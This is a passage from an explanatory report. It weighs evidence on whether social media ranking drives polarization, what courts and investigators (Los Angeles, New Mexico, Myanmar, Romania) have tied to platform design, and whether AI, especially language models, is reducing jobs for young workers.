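Gauthier and colleagues explain how this could happen. They used a browser extension to compare the two feeds for several hundred participants. The algorithmic feed contained more political posts, with a larger increase in conservative posts than in liberal ones. It also contained more posts from political activists and less than half as many from news organizations. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. On X, following an account also adds its posts to the chronological feed. By the end of the study, their chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people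 who had never switched. People who followed these accounts because of the algorithm would keep seeing their posts after switching it off.

If this explanation is right, the null result for the chronological feed in the Meta studies is less reassuring. Those participants had already been using Facebook's or Instagram's algorithm, and a chronological feed would still have shown them the accounts they had come to follow. But the explanation is uncertain. The researchers inferred that the effect lasts by comparing groups, not by switching the algorithm on and then off for the same people. People who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed might also respond differently from people who had kept the default. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they could not adjust for personality.

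The feed did not make participants more likely to identify with a different party, and it did not change affective polarization. The polarization result does not contradict the finding of Piccardi and colleagues, because a chronological feed can also contain many hostile posts. The opinions that changed were about current events, on which people may be less settled than on their party. The shifts came mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

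The result covers one platform during one summer, and the direction of the shift may depend on the owner's preferences. Elon Musk had bought the company the previous autumn, but an earlier study found that its algorithm already favoured right-wing content before the purchase.

### Five alternative rankings

If the current rankings have political effects, other rankings might have better ones. Stray and colleagues held a competition for ranking systems that could reduce hostility or inform people better, then tested three entries and two systems of their own. A browser extension applied the systems to Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, around another presidential election, with 9,386 participants, including a control group.

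Two of the systems only reordered existing posts and comments. One promoted those that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and the other also demoted insults and moral outrage. The remaining three added posts to the feed. One chose political posts that both Republicans and Democrats were likely to find valuable, another chose posts that went against political stereotypes, and the last added news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum.

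Taken together, the five systems reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The index combined the thermometer gap with how comfortable people would be having friends from each party. The thermometer gap alone fell by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of 40, but this change was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The estimated effect of each system was a reduction in polarization, but only two were individually significant. The system that both promoted compassion and demoted insults and outrage reduced the index by 0.042 standard deviations, and the one that added news reduced it by 0.044.

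The researchers found no effect on support for political violence, empathy with the other side, well-being or news knowledge, although general trust in other people rose slightly. Participants reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms, mainly those whose feeds had gained news or posts that defied stereotypes. They spent less time on Facebook and Reddit, but about 20 seconds a day more on X, where the average was only three minutes. X's own ranking therefore did not maximize the time people spent there.

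The effect was small, but participants' exposure to the treatment was also limited. The extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Participants averaged less than nine minutes a day on the three sites in the browser. Most of the systems did not start until October, and the last survey was in January, so the opinions reflect about three or four months of treatment rather than six. Only 3,739 people answered that last survey. The researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between the treatment and control groups, but the smaller sample makes a small effect harder to estimate precisely.

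### YouTube

The evidence on YouTube is thinner, partly because it comes from imitations of the site. Many people fear that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers from ordinary videos to increasingly extreme ones. In experiments on YouTube-style recommendations, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025, Liu and colleagues found that short-term exposure to one-sided recommendations had only limited effects on polarization. Stray and colleagues class this work with laboratory studies on simulated platforms, whose results may not carry over to real use.

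Gauthier and colleagues report that other research on YouTube's algorithm has found little evidence of filter bubbles, the narrow selections of congenial content that personalization might create. This counts against the idea that the algorithm keeps most viewers in such bubbles. It does not show how years of recommendations affect the few who constantly watch extreme videos, and short experiments are poorly suited to measuring that effect.

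### Small effects and close elections

The 2000 US presidential election was decided by 537 votes in Florida. In a contest that close, a feed could decide the result without noticeably affecting most people. Suppose half of all voters use a platform, and its feed persuades one in a hundred of those users to switch from one candidate to the other. The first candidate loses half a percentage point and the second gains half a point, so the margin changes by one point.

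An experiment can easily miss an effect of this size. Nyhan and colleagues planned a sample large enough to detect a change of 1.6 percentage points in vote choice among likely voters. That is a small effect by the standards of political science, but many elections have a smaller margin.

A feed can make voters more hostile without helping either candidate. If Democrats and Republicans both become 2 degrees colder towards each other, the election result may stay the same. To change who wins, a feed has to move more people one way than the other, or affect which side turns out to vote. The shift on X was in one direction, so it is more relevant to elections than the results on affective polarization. But it was a shift in opinions, and the researchers found no change in party identification. None of the experiments described above showed that a ranking changed how people voted.

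Gauthier and colleagues cite a study from the 2020 election in which leaving Facebook reduced reported support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the threshold its researchers had set in advance. People who leave Facebook also lose much more than its algorithm, so any effect may have other causes.

### What experiments on individuals miss

All of these experiments compared people with altered feeds to people without them, but both groups lived in the same society. They heard the same politicians, watched the same television and talked to friends who mostly still had ordinary feeds. If social media has made politicians, television and friends more hostile, it has done so for both groups, so the effect would not show up as a difference between them.

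A simple model shows why. Suppose that a person's hostility depends on their own feed and on everyone else's:

hostility = a × (own feed) + b × (share of other people with a hostile feed)

Suppose having a hostile feed raises a person's hostility by a, and other people's hostile feeds raise it by b times the share of others who have one. When researchers change the feeds of a few thousand people, that share stays close to 1 for everybody. The second effect is then the same in both groups, so the experiment measures only a. Changing the feed for the whole country would change hostility by a + b. If a is 2 degrees and b is 6, the experiment would measure an effect of 2 degrees when the full effect is 8.

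Nobody has measured b. Stray and colleagues expect it to make the total larger, because less polarized users share less polarizing posts, and because politicians and journalists adapt to what the ranking rewards. The Polish party that reportedly turned more negative after Facebook's 2018 change may be an example of such adaptation. But b could also be negative, because politicians who found that attacks no longer spread on social media might put more of them on television.

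The ranking program also adapts to users' reactions. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a short-video platform that showed some users clips of celebrities urging them to go to sleep. Late-night use by these people rose by almost 15 per cent, and the increase in engagement lasted for weeks after the campaign. According to the researchers, the recommender learned from people's reactions that they liked celebrity videos, and then showed them more. The experiment was not political, but it shows that changing a feed can set off further changes that its designers did not intend.

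To measure the full effect, researchers would have to change the feeds of everyone in randomly chosen towns or countries and compare them over several years with places where feeds stayed the same.

### Two readings of the same numbers

Sceptics can point to large studies of several popular explanations that found no effect on attitudes. The introduction to the Niskanen Center's interview with Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, concludes that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization". Even when Piccardi and colleagues removed nine tenths of hostile posts from view, people warmed to the other party by only 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

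History also supports the sceptics. Affective polarization in the United States was already growing in the 1980s and 1990s, before social media existed. The economists Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro found that between 1996 and 2012 polarization grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet. They also found that polarization has risen in some countries and fallen in others in recent decades, although social media has spread almost everywhere.

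People who are more worried can reply that most of the null results come from taking something away from users the algorithm had already influenced. When Gauthier and colleagues switched an algorithm on, opinions moved within weeks. A two-degree change in a single week is also large if it lasts and builds up, and platforms can rank feeds for hundreds of millions of people for years. On this view, the history shows only that social media did not start the trend, and it could still have made the trend worse, especially after 2012.

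The sceptics have the better case on hostility between parties. It was rising before the feeds existed, and no experiment has shown that a platform's own ranking makes people more hostile than a chronological feed does. The worried side has the stronger evidence on opinions about current events, although that evidence comes mainly from a study of 1,206 users of X. The study also points to a danger that has little to do with stupid machines, because X's ranking moved people's views in one direction and a platform's owner can choose what its ranking promotes.

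## What harm have courts and investigators tied to social media ranking?

Researchers can reorder people's feeds for a few weeks and survey them afterwards, but they can't ethically try to make a child depressed or provoke a massacre. Much of the evidence about social media's part in such harms therefore comes from courts, regulators and human rights investigators, who work from testimony and internal documents. Their standards of proof differ, and their cases are rarely about ranking alone. A lawsuit over Instagram, for example, may also cover notifications and beauty filters.

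### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley or K.G.M. According to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026), the jury was the first to award damages for the design of social media platforms rather than for the content users post. The distinction matters because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, generally protects platforms from liability for users' posts.

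Kaley began using YouTube at six and Instagram a few years later. She testified that cyberbullying made her feel bad but that staying away from social media made her feel worse, so she kept scrolling. Mark Zuckerberg told the same jury that people who were not having a good experience would have no reason to keep using the product. Impulse may be one reason. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, it can keep people scrolling after they have stopped benefiting.

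In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), jurors found that Meta was negligent in the design or operation of Instagram, that this negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming Kaley, and that Meta had failed to warn of a danger it should have known about. They found the same about YouTube. In California, a substantial factor must be more than trivial, but it need not be the main cause.

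In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff must show that a claim is more likely true than not, and nine of the twelve jurors must agree. Ten agreed on negligence and harm, and nine on the damages. The jury awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and $3 million as punishment, with Meta to pay 70 per cent. *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct* required a higher standard of proof for the punitive part, "clear and convincing evidence" of malice, oppression or fraud. Under California law, malice can mean a conscious disregard for the safety of others, so the jurors did not have to believe that anyone at Meta wanted to hurt children.

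The companies blamed Kaley's home life and pointed to medical records that described abuse. They also noted that her therapist had never recorded social media as a cause of her problems. Google's data showed that she watched YouTube Shorts, a feed of brief videos, for about one minute a day on average, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026).

We can learn little about ranking from the verdict, because the lawyers attacked autoplay, infinite scroll, notifications and algorithmic recommendations together, and the jurors answered a single question about all of them. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that Kaley testified about beauty filters and about running to the school bathroom to check her likes, neither of which depends on which posts the recommender puts first.

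Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. A second trial in Los Angeles ended during jury selection. Meta had settled with both plaintiffs by 30 October, and Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled with them the following Monday. No other case in the Los Angeles group had reached a verdict by then.

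### New Mexico and the settlement with the states

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public about how safe its platforms were for children, a finding about the company's statements as much as its software. The jury counted 75,000 violations of a consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

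In the second phase of the case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard three weeks of testimony without a jury. On 6 August he ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal category states have traditionally used against people who block roads or pollute rivers. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports that he named content recommendations, along with endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications, among the features that had contributed to higher rates of depression, self-harm and eating disorders. The ruling goes much further than the Los Angeles verdict because it concerns young people across a whole state. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million, most of it for treatment.

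Even so, Biedscheid did not order Meta to change its algorithms. The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026), drawing on a CNBC report, reports that he thought such an order might conflict with Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech. He did order limits on how long teenagers could use the apps, among other measures. Meta said it would appeal.

In October another judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico a larger penalty, $25 billion, for deceptive statements. The penalty has little to do with ranking. The case came after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica harvested Facebook data. Schuettler (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, reports that the jury found against Meta on privacy but rejected claims that it had lied about removing harmful content.

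The biggest case about young users was settled before a verdict. Four states' case against Meta went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, on 18 August, and eight days later the company agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. Meta did not admit wrongdoing, so the settlement established no facts about harm. The maximum payment is spread over ten years and in total amounts to less than a tenth of Meta's revenue for 2025.

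The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes Meta agreed to, which still needed a court's approval at the time. By default, users under 18 get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and cannot use them between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift these limits. Meta must also hide like counts from these users, silence their notifications at night and during school, and pay for an independent auditor. According to Stateline's *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026), about 30 per cent of the money is due only if TikTok and YouTube accept similar limits and also make payments.

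Of the listed changes, only the requirement to offer teenagers a feed that is not personalized directly affects ranking. Its effect will depend on how many choose that feed. GBH (2026) reports that prompts will show teenagers how to turn personalization off, but most people keep the default setting, as most of the X users Gauthier and colleagues studied had done.

### Do the verdicts punish speech?

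Meta told The American Bazaar (2026) that the plaintiffs' theory in Los Angeles was an attempt to get round Section 230 and the First Amendment, which protects free speech. This objection is serious because an endless feed of blank posts would addict nobody, so the design seems able to do harm only through what people read and watch. If so, penalties for the design also indirectly punish the content.

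Kuhl answered that there was substantial evidence of harm from Instagram's design "regardless of any of the content found on that platform". This separation of design from content is easier to accept for a notification, which can wake a child at night whatever it says, than for a recommender, which is built to choose content. A newspaper editor also chooses what goes on the front page, and a court could not punish the editor for making it too interesting.

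In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court majority wrote that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders other people's posts according to its own standards. But the justices expressly left open the case of feeds that respond only to how users behave online. Facebook's ranker has added up predicted clicks and comments, which is close to that description, but it has also demoted misinformation, which means applying an editorial standard. The appeals may therefore depend on technical details of ranking that the Los Angeles jury did not have to consider.

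Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights group, raised a separate objection to the settlement. She told Stateline that it would subject all users to invasive age checks and limit every child's access regardless of individual needs.

### Has social media caused the decline in young people's mental health?

In a large government survey, the proportion of American teenagers who had suffered a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 8 per cent in 2011 to about 16 per cent in 2019. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames the move to a childhood spent on smartphones and social media. Reviewing the book in *Nature*, the psychologist Candice Odgers replied that most of the evidence is correlational, and that teenagers who are already struggling may use social media more.

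Surveys have not settled whether social media harms adolescents' well-being. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being. Jean Twenge, Haidt and colleagues responded that this analysis combined social media with television and games, and they found stronger associations when they looked at social media and girls. Neither analysis can show whether the social media use or the unhappiness came first.

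The strongest evidence for Haidt's side may be a natural experiment. Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time from 2004, which let Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compare students at colleges that already had it with those at colleges that did not. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), they estimate that its arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Because Facebook reached whole campuses, this estimate includes the influence of other people's use, which experiments on individuals miss. The study is evidence against social media but hardly against ranking, because Facebook was mostly a collection of profile pages when it first arrived on these campuses and did not introduce its News Feed until September 2006. The researchers' explanation for the harm is that students compared themselves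 unfavourably with their peers.

Randomized experiments have found effects of similar or smaller size. Before the 2020 US election, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues paid about 35,000 people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram. Those who stayed off for six weeks reported better moods than those who stayed off for one, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. Either effect would move the middle person in a group of 100, ranked by mood, up about two places. In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments and found an average effect of 0.09 standard deviations, which he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that Ferguson had mixed long breaks with very short ones, when people may feel worse because they miss the habit.

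By a rough calculation, a rise in depression from 8 to 16 per cent requires the whole distribution of mental health to shift by about 0.4 standard deviations, if that distribution is a bell curve and depression means falling below a fixed point on it. The effect estimated in the campus study would account for about a fifth of that shift, and the effects in the deactivation experiments for less. However, the campus study covered college students using an early version of Facebook, and the deactivation experiments covered adults. Nobody has randomly assigned thirteen-year-olds, individually or by school, to spend years with or without Instagram.

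A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research and concluded in a 2023 report that it did not support the claim that social media causes population-level changes in adolescent health, although the committee recognized that individuals could be harmed. Biedscheid's ruling therefore goes further than the research supports. The effect on children may well be larger than the adult experiments suggest, but the evidence so far does not show that social media caused most of the decline, and there is even less evidence about how much of the harm came from ranking.

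### European action on addictive design

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, requires them to assess the risks their systems create, including risks to minors and to mental health, and to take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. Regulators can fine a company that fails to do this up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, without having to prove that its platform injured anyone. The act also requires the largest platforms to offer every user a feed that is not based on profiling.

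In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke these rules. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalized recommender, and said that TikTok had paid too little attention to signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spent on the app at night. It suggested that TikTok might have to change the recommender, a change Biedscheid had declined to order in New Mexico. TikTok rejected the finding. A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's case so that the company can respond before a final decision.

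### Myanmar

The most serious accusation against a social media company concerns the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. In August 2017 the country's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. The UN Human Rights Council had already set up a fact-finding mission into abuses there. In 2018 the mission called 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate and recommended that prosecutors investigate senior generals for genocide.

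The mission's standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to conclude", which is enough to justify an investigation but well short of what a criminal conviction requires. The mission described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hatred, in a country where for most users Facebook was the internet, and called the company's response slow and ineffective. Marzuki Darusman, who led the mission, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role". In its written report, the mission was more careful about causes. It called for an independent and thorough examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence, a question it did not think it had answered itself.

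The mission also put little of the blame on ranking. Its report is mainly about the people who posted the hatred, including officials and nationalist monks, and about Facebook's failure to take it down. Reuters later reported that in early 2015 only two people reviewing posts for the company spoke Burmese. When Facebook removed accounts and pages linked to the army in August 2018, almost 12 million people had been following them, and a chronological feed would also have shown those followers what the army posted.

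In *The Social Atrocity* (2022), Amnesty International argued that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified anti-Rohingya content because it drew engagement. It relied on interviews with Rohingya refugees and on documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. Amnesty concluded that Meta had "substantially contributed" to the abuses against the Rohingya and owed the victims compensation. The term comes from UN principles on business and human rights, which distinguish between causing an abuse and contributing to it. Amnesty is a campaigning organization, and no court tested its conclusion.

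One of the leaked documents gives a rare figure for the effect of ranking. It states that more than 70 per cent of the views of a video of Wirathu, a monk notorious for preaching against Muslims, came from "chaining", in which Facebook suggests another video to somebody who has just watched one. So most viewers had not gone looking for Wirathu. But the document dates from 2020, three years after the massacres, and a figure for one video cannot establish what ranking did in 2017. Facebook also began weighting comments more heavily too late to have contributed to the massacres, though in 2017 it was already ranking by engagement and giving extra weight to angry reactions.

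Neither investigation estimated what percentage of the blame belonged to ranking, and it is hard to see how either could have. The mechanism Amnesty described is plausible, and research elsewhere supports part of it. The economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that attacks on refugees in Germany rose with anti-refugee posts on Facebook, especially in places where more people used it, and that the link weakened during local internet outages. Their findings are evidence that social media can increase violence, but they do not separate the effect of the feed's ranking from the effect of the posts themselves, and they come from a country whose army was not organizing the attacks.

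### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23 per cent of the vote. Most polls had put him in single digits, and he had declared no campaign spending. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election.

The court acted after the president declassified intelligence documents that described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them dated from 2016 and had been mostly dormant. Organizers allegedly used the messaging app Telegram to tell people which hashtags to use and how to avoid TikTok's checks. One TikTok user allegedly paid $381,000 to others who promoted Georgescu. Some influencers described an ideal president without naming anyone, and commenters then named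 Georgescu.

This would work on a recommender for the same reason that comments of "yes" once worked on Facebook. The larger audience would then add real reactions to the organized ones. According to the documents, TikTok also failed to mark Georgescu's videos as political advertising, and as a result showed them far more widely than videos of candidates who had followed the labelling rules.

The judges concluded that this had distorted voters' choices and given one candidate an unfair advantage, but they did not estimate how many votes it had changed. Georgescu received about 2.1 million votes and the third-placed candidate about 1.77 million, so he would have missed the run-off if roughly one in six of his voters had stayed at home. It is unknown whether TikTok persuaded that many people. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned in January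 2025 that courts should not annul an election based only on classified intelligence, and that the influence of online campaigning on voters is hard to prove.

The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu. The authorities barred him from the repeat election in May 2025, but another far-right candidate, George Simion, won the first round with about 41 per cent of the vote before losing the run-off to Nicușor Dan. Voters' support for a far-right candidate evidently did not depend on the accounts in the documents.

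The European Commission opened an investigation of TikTok on 17 December 2024. It is examining whether the company did enough to stop coordinated accounts from exploiting its recommender, and how it handled political advertising. When the Commission announced its finding on addictive design more than a year later, it had not reached a conclusion about the election.

### Legal fault and causal effect

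A court can find fault without measuring an effect. The $375 million penalty in New Mexico was for misleading statements, and the state's $25 billion case shows that such a penalty can fall far short of proving injury. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that Meta's lawyer objected that the state had never shown that anyone in New Mexico saw the statements or was harmed by them, but the judge still imposed the fine.

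When a court does consider cause, it asks whether a company's conduct contributed to a particular harm. A researcher asks how much an outcome would change under a specific alternative, such as a chronological feed or no Instagram at all. Their answers can both be right even when they seem to conflict. Suppose that Instagram leaves one user in fifty worse off by 3 standard deviations, a catastrophe for that person, and does not affect the other forty-nine. A jury would be right to see a serious injury to the harmed user, even though the average effect is only 0.06 standard deviations, about what Allcott and colleagues found for Facebook.

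But the same average could come from a slight effect on everybody, and a jury trial cannot show which explanation is right. Jurors can examine Kaley's life, but they cannot compare it with the same upbringing without a phone. The people who sue are those who believe they were hurt, so even many verdicts would not show how common the injury is.

The settlement may help fill the gap. It creates an independent research foundation, and CyberInsider reports that Meta will give it data from users who consent. Florida did not join the settlement, so if Meta introduces the time limits only where it has to, researchers could measure the effect of a two-hour daily limit by comparing teenagers in Florida with those in neighbouring Georgia and Alabama. To measure the effect of the ranking, someone would have to change the ranking while keeping the time limits the same.

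## Is AI taking people's jobs?

A machine can cause displacement, the loss of work for people whose tasks it takes over, even when it makes no mistakes. For example, a clerk can lose a job to a program that processes invoices perfectly. Whether that happens depends on what else the job involves and on what employers and customers do with the money they save.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat a job as a set of tasks. A bookkeeper, for example, records payments, chases late invoices and explains the accounts to the owner. Software may take over the recording but leave the rest to the bookkeeper.

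In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo explain why automation can reduce or increase demand for workers. It displaces people from tasks that machines can now do. But it also lowers costs, and when goods get cheaper, people buy more of them or spend the savings on something else, which creates work in tasks that machines can't do. New technology also brings new tasks, such as writing software, in which people have an advantage at first.

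In the simplest version of the model, the number of workers stays the same and:

average wage = (share of tasks that people do) × (output per worker)

Suppose people do 80 per cent of tasks and automation cuts this to 72 per cent. Wages then fall unless output per worker rises by more than 11 per cent. A machine far better than the people it replaces might raise output that much, but one only slightly cheaper would not. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the slightly cheaper kind "so-so technologies", citing examples such as self-checkout tills and automated telephone menus. In this model, a mediocre machine is worse for workers than an excellent one that takes over the same tasks. This is closer to the complaint about artificial stupidity than to the fear of superintelligence.

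Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that in the United States between 1947 and 1987, new tasks created about as much demand for labour as automation removed. Over the next 30 years, automation sped up and new tasks arrived more slowly.

### When cheaper output creates work

Employment in an occupation can rise even when each piece of work needs half as much labour. Suppose AI doubles what each translator produces, and the price of a translation falls by half. The effect on jobs depends on e, the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to price. When the price halves, they buy 2^e times as many translations, and each one takes half as much labour as before. Employment therefore changes by this factor:

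2^e × 1/2 = 2^(e−1)

| e | Translations sold | Translators employed, if there were 100 before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as many | 71 |
| 1 | 2 times as many | 100 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as many | 141 |

The formula assumes that customers get the whole saving. If translation agencies keep half of it and cut their prices by only a quarter, an elasticity of 1.5 leaves 77 translators instead of 141. Employment would then hold steady only if the elasticity were about 2.4.

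Elasticity also changes over time. The economist James Bessen found that machines removed 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth in nineteenth-century America, yet the number of weavers grew, because people wanted much more cloth once it was cheap. In the twentieth century most people already had plenty of cloth, and further automation reduced the number of jobs. Nobody knows the elasticity for most of the work that language models can do, so this economic model cannot predict whether language models will create or destroy jobs overall.

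### Robots and early AI

Industrial robots are the best-studied case of narrow automation. Most repeated programmed movements, such as welding a car door, and many contained nothing an engineer would call AI.

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007, with differing shares of jobs in industries that were adopting robots, such as car manufacturing. American companies might have bought robots in response to other problems that were also reducing employment, so the researchers used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe to predict which areas would be affected. They estimated that, nationally, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the proportion of people in work by 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages by 0.42 per cent. The areas that got the robots lost about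 twice as much, because the benefits of cheaper goods went partly to people elsewhere.

The results were different in Germany, which had far more robots per worker. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that each robot reduced the number of manufacturing jobs by about two between 1994 and 2014, but that service industries added enough jobs to make up for the loss. Factory workers mostly kept their jobs, while companies hired fewer young people.

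There is less evidence about narrow AI itself. Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues (2022) examined almost all online job advertisements in the United States from 2010 to 2018, before chatbots were widely used. Workplaces whose tasks suited the AI of the time hired more AI specialists and advertised fewer other jobs. But the researchers could not detect any effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries.

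### Young workers since ChatGPT

Most research on AI and jobs since late 2022 is about language models. These are general-purpose systems, so any job losses they cause are not evidence about the effects of narrow AI.

The best-known study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first published in August 2025 and updated a year later. It uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. It divides occupations into five groups by "exposure", an estimate of how easily a language model could automate their tasks. Software development and customer service are among the more exposed.

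Total employment in these firms grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there was no mass displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 is about 0.81). This gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

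Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them. German manufacturers did the same when they bought robots. Base pay hardly changed, although the data leave out bonuses and shares.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data from Anthropic on how people use its chatbot, Claude. Some users hand Claude a whole task, while others work on it with Claude. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people tended to hand tasks over. Where they tended to collaborate, it did not fall, and employment of workers over 40 rose slightly. One possible explanation is that language models are better at knowledge learned from books, which is much of what a new graduate has to offer, than at knowledge gained from experience.

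Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them were in exposed occupations. A 19 per cent shortfall among these exposed workers is about 1 per cent of all the jobs in the sample. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 2026) also found a link between exposure and falling employment only among the young. It concluded that AI had so far affected total unemployment only slightly.

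### Rival explanations

Several other things happened around the time of ChatGPT's release. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, which made it more expensive for companies to expand. Many firms, especially in technology, had hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting back. A 2022 tax change also stopped American companies from deducting the full cost of developing software in the year they spent the money, which made programmers more expensive to employ.

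Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the explanations based on technology firms by removing those firms from the data, and then computer occupations. The gap for young workers hardly changed, which counts against both the tax change and a slump confined to technology. The gap also kept growing after Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in 2025.

For interest rates, they used earlier research on which occupations lose the most jobs when rates rise. Construction is one of them and has little exposure to AI. The table gives the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, after adjusting for characteristics of the occupations.

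| Adjusted for | Difference in growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Amount of remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates therefore explain almost none of the difference. However, the measure comes from rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that produce goods, so it may understate how much the 2022 increases hurt office work. High rates remain a possible explanation for weak hiring in general, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) gave them as a reason.

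Education is a more serious alternative explanation. Adjusting for it halves the difference, and the estimate that adjusts for all three factors is no longer statistically significant. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as what they missed when universities closed during the pandemic. But if language models are best at the knowledge that universities teach, adjusting for education also removes part of AI's effect. Missed university teaching also cannot explain why the gap between more and less exposed occupations appears among jobs that few graduates do.

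The pandemic also affected the data. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall, which had happened by November 2022, only reversed the earlier rise. The remaining 17 points are harder to attribute to pandemic hiring.

The payroll data may also overstate the national gap between the most and least exposed occupations, since they come mostly from larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13.2 points in these data but only 2.2 points, and not statistically significant, in the government's large American Community Survey. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services but diverge on education, health and public administration.

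So something has gone wrong for young people in office jobs exposed to AI, and AI is a better explanation than interest rates or tax rules. But the 19 per cent figure is not an estimate of AI's effect, and it probably should not be applied to the whole country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not causal estimates.

### Do firms that use AI employ fewer people?

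If AI is reducing employment, the effect might be largest in firms that use it. Denmark has unusually good data for testing this. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, including accounting, journalism and software development. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours, then compared how these changed for people who used chatbots and for similar people who did not.

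By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, the average effect of chatbots on earnings and hours was close to zero, and effects larger than 2 per cent could be ruled out. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not grow or shrink differently from others. Employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark, as in the United States, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not drive the decline.

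Chatbots did change people's work. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17 per cent of users said they had taken on new tasks, such as checking the chatbot's output. These are a small example of the new tasks in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. Most users said they used the saved time for other parts of their job.

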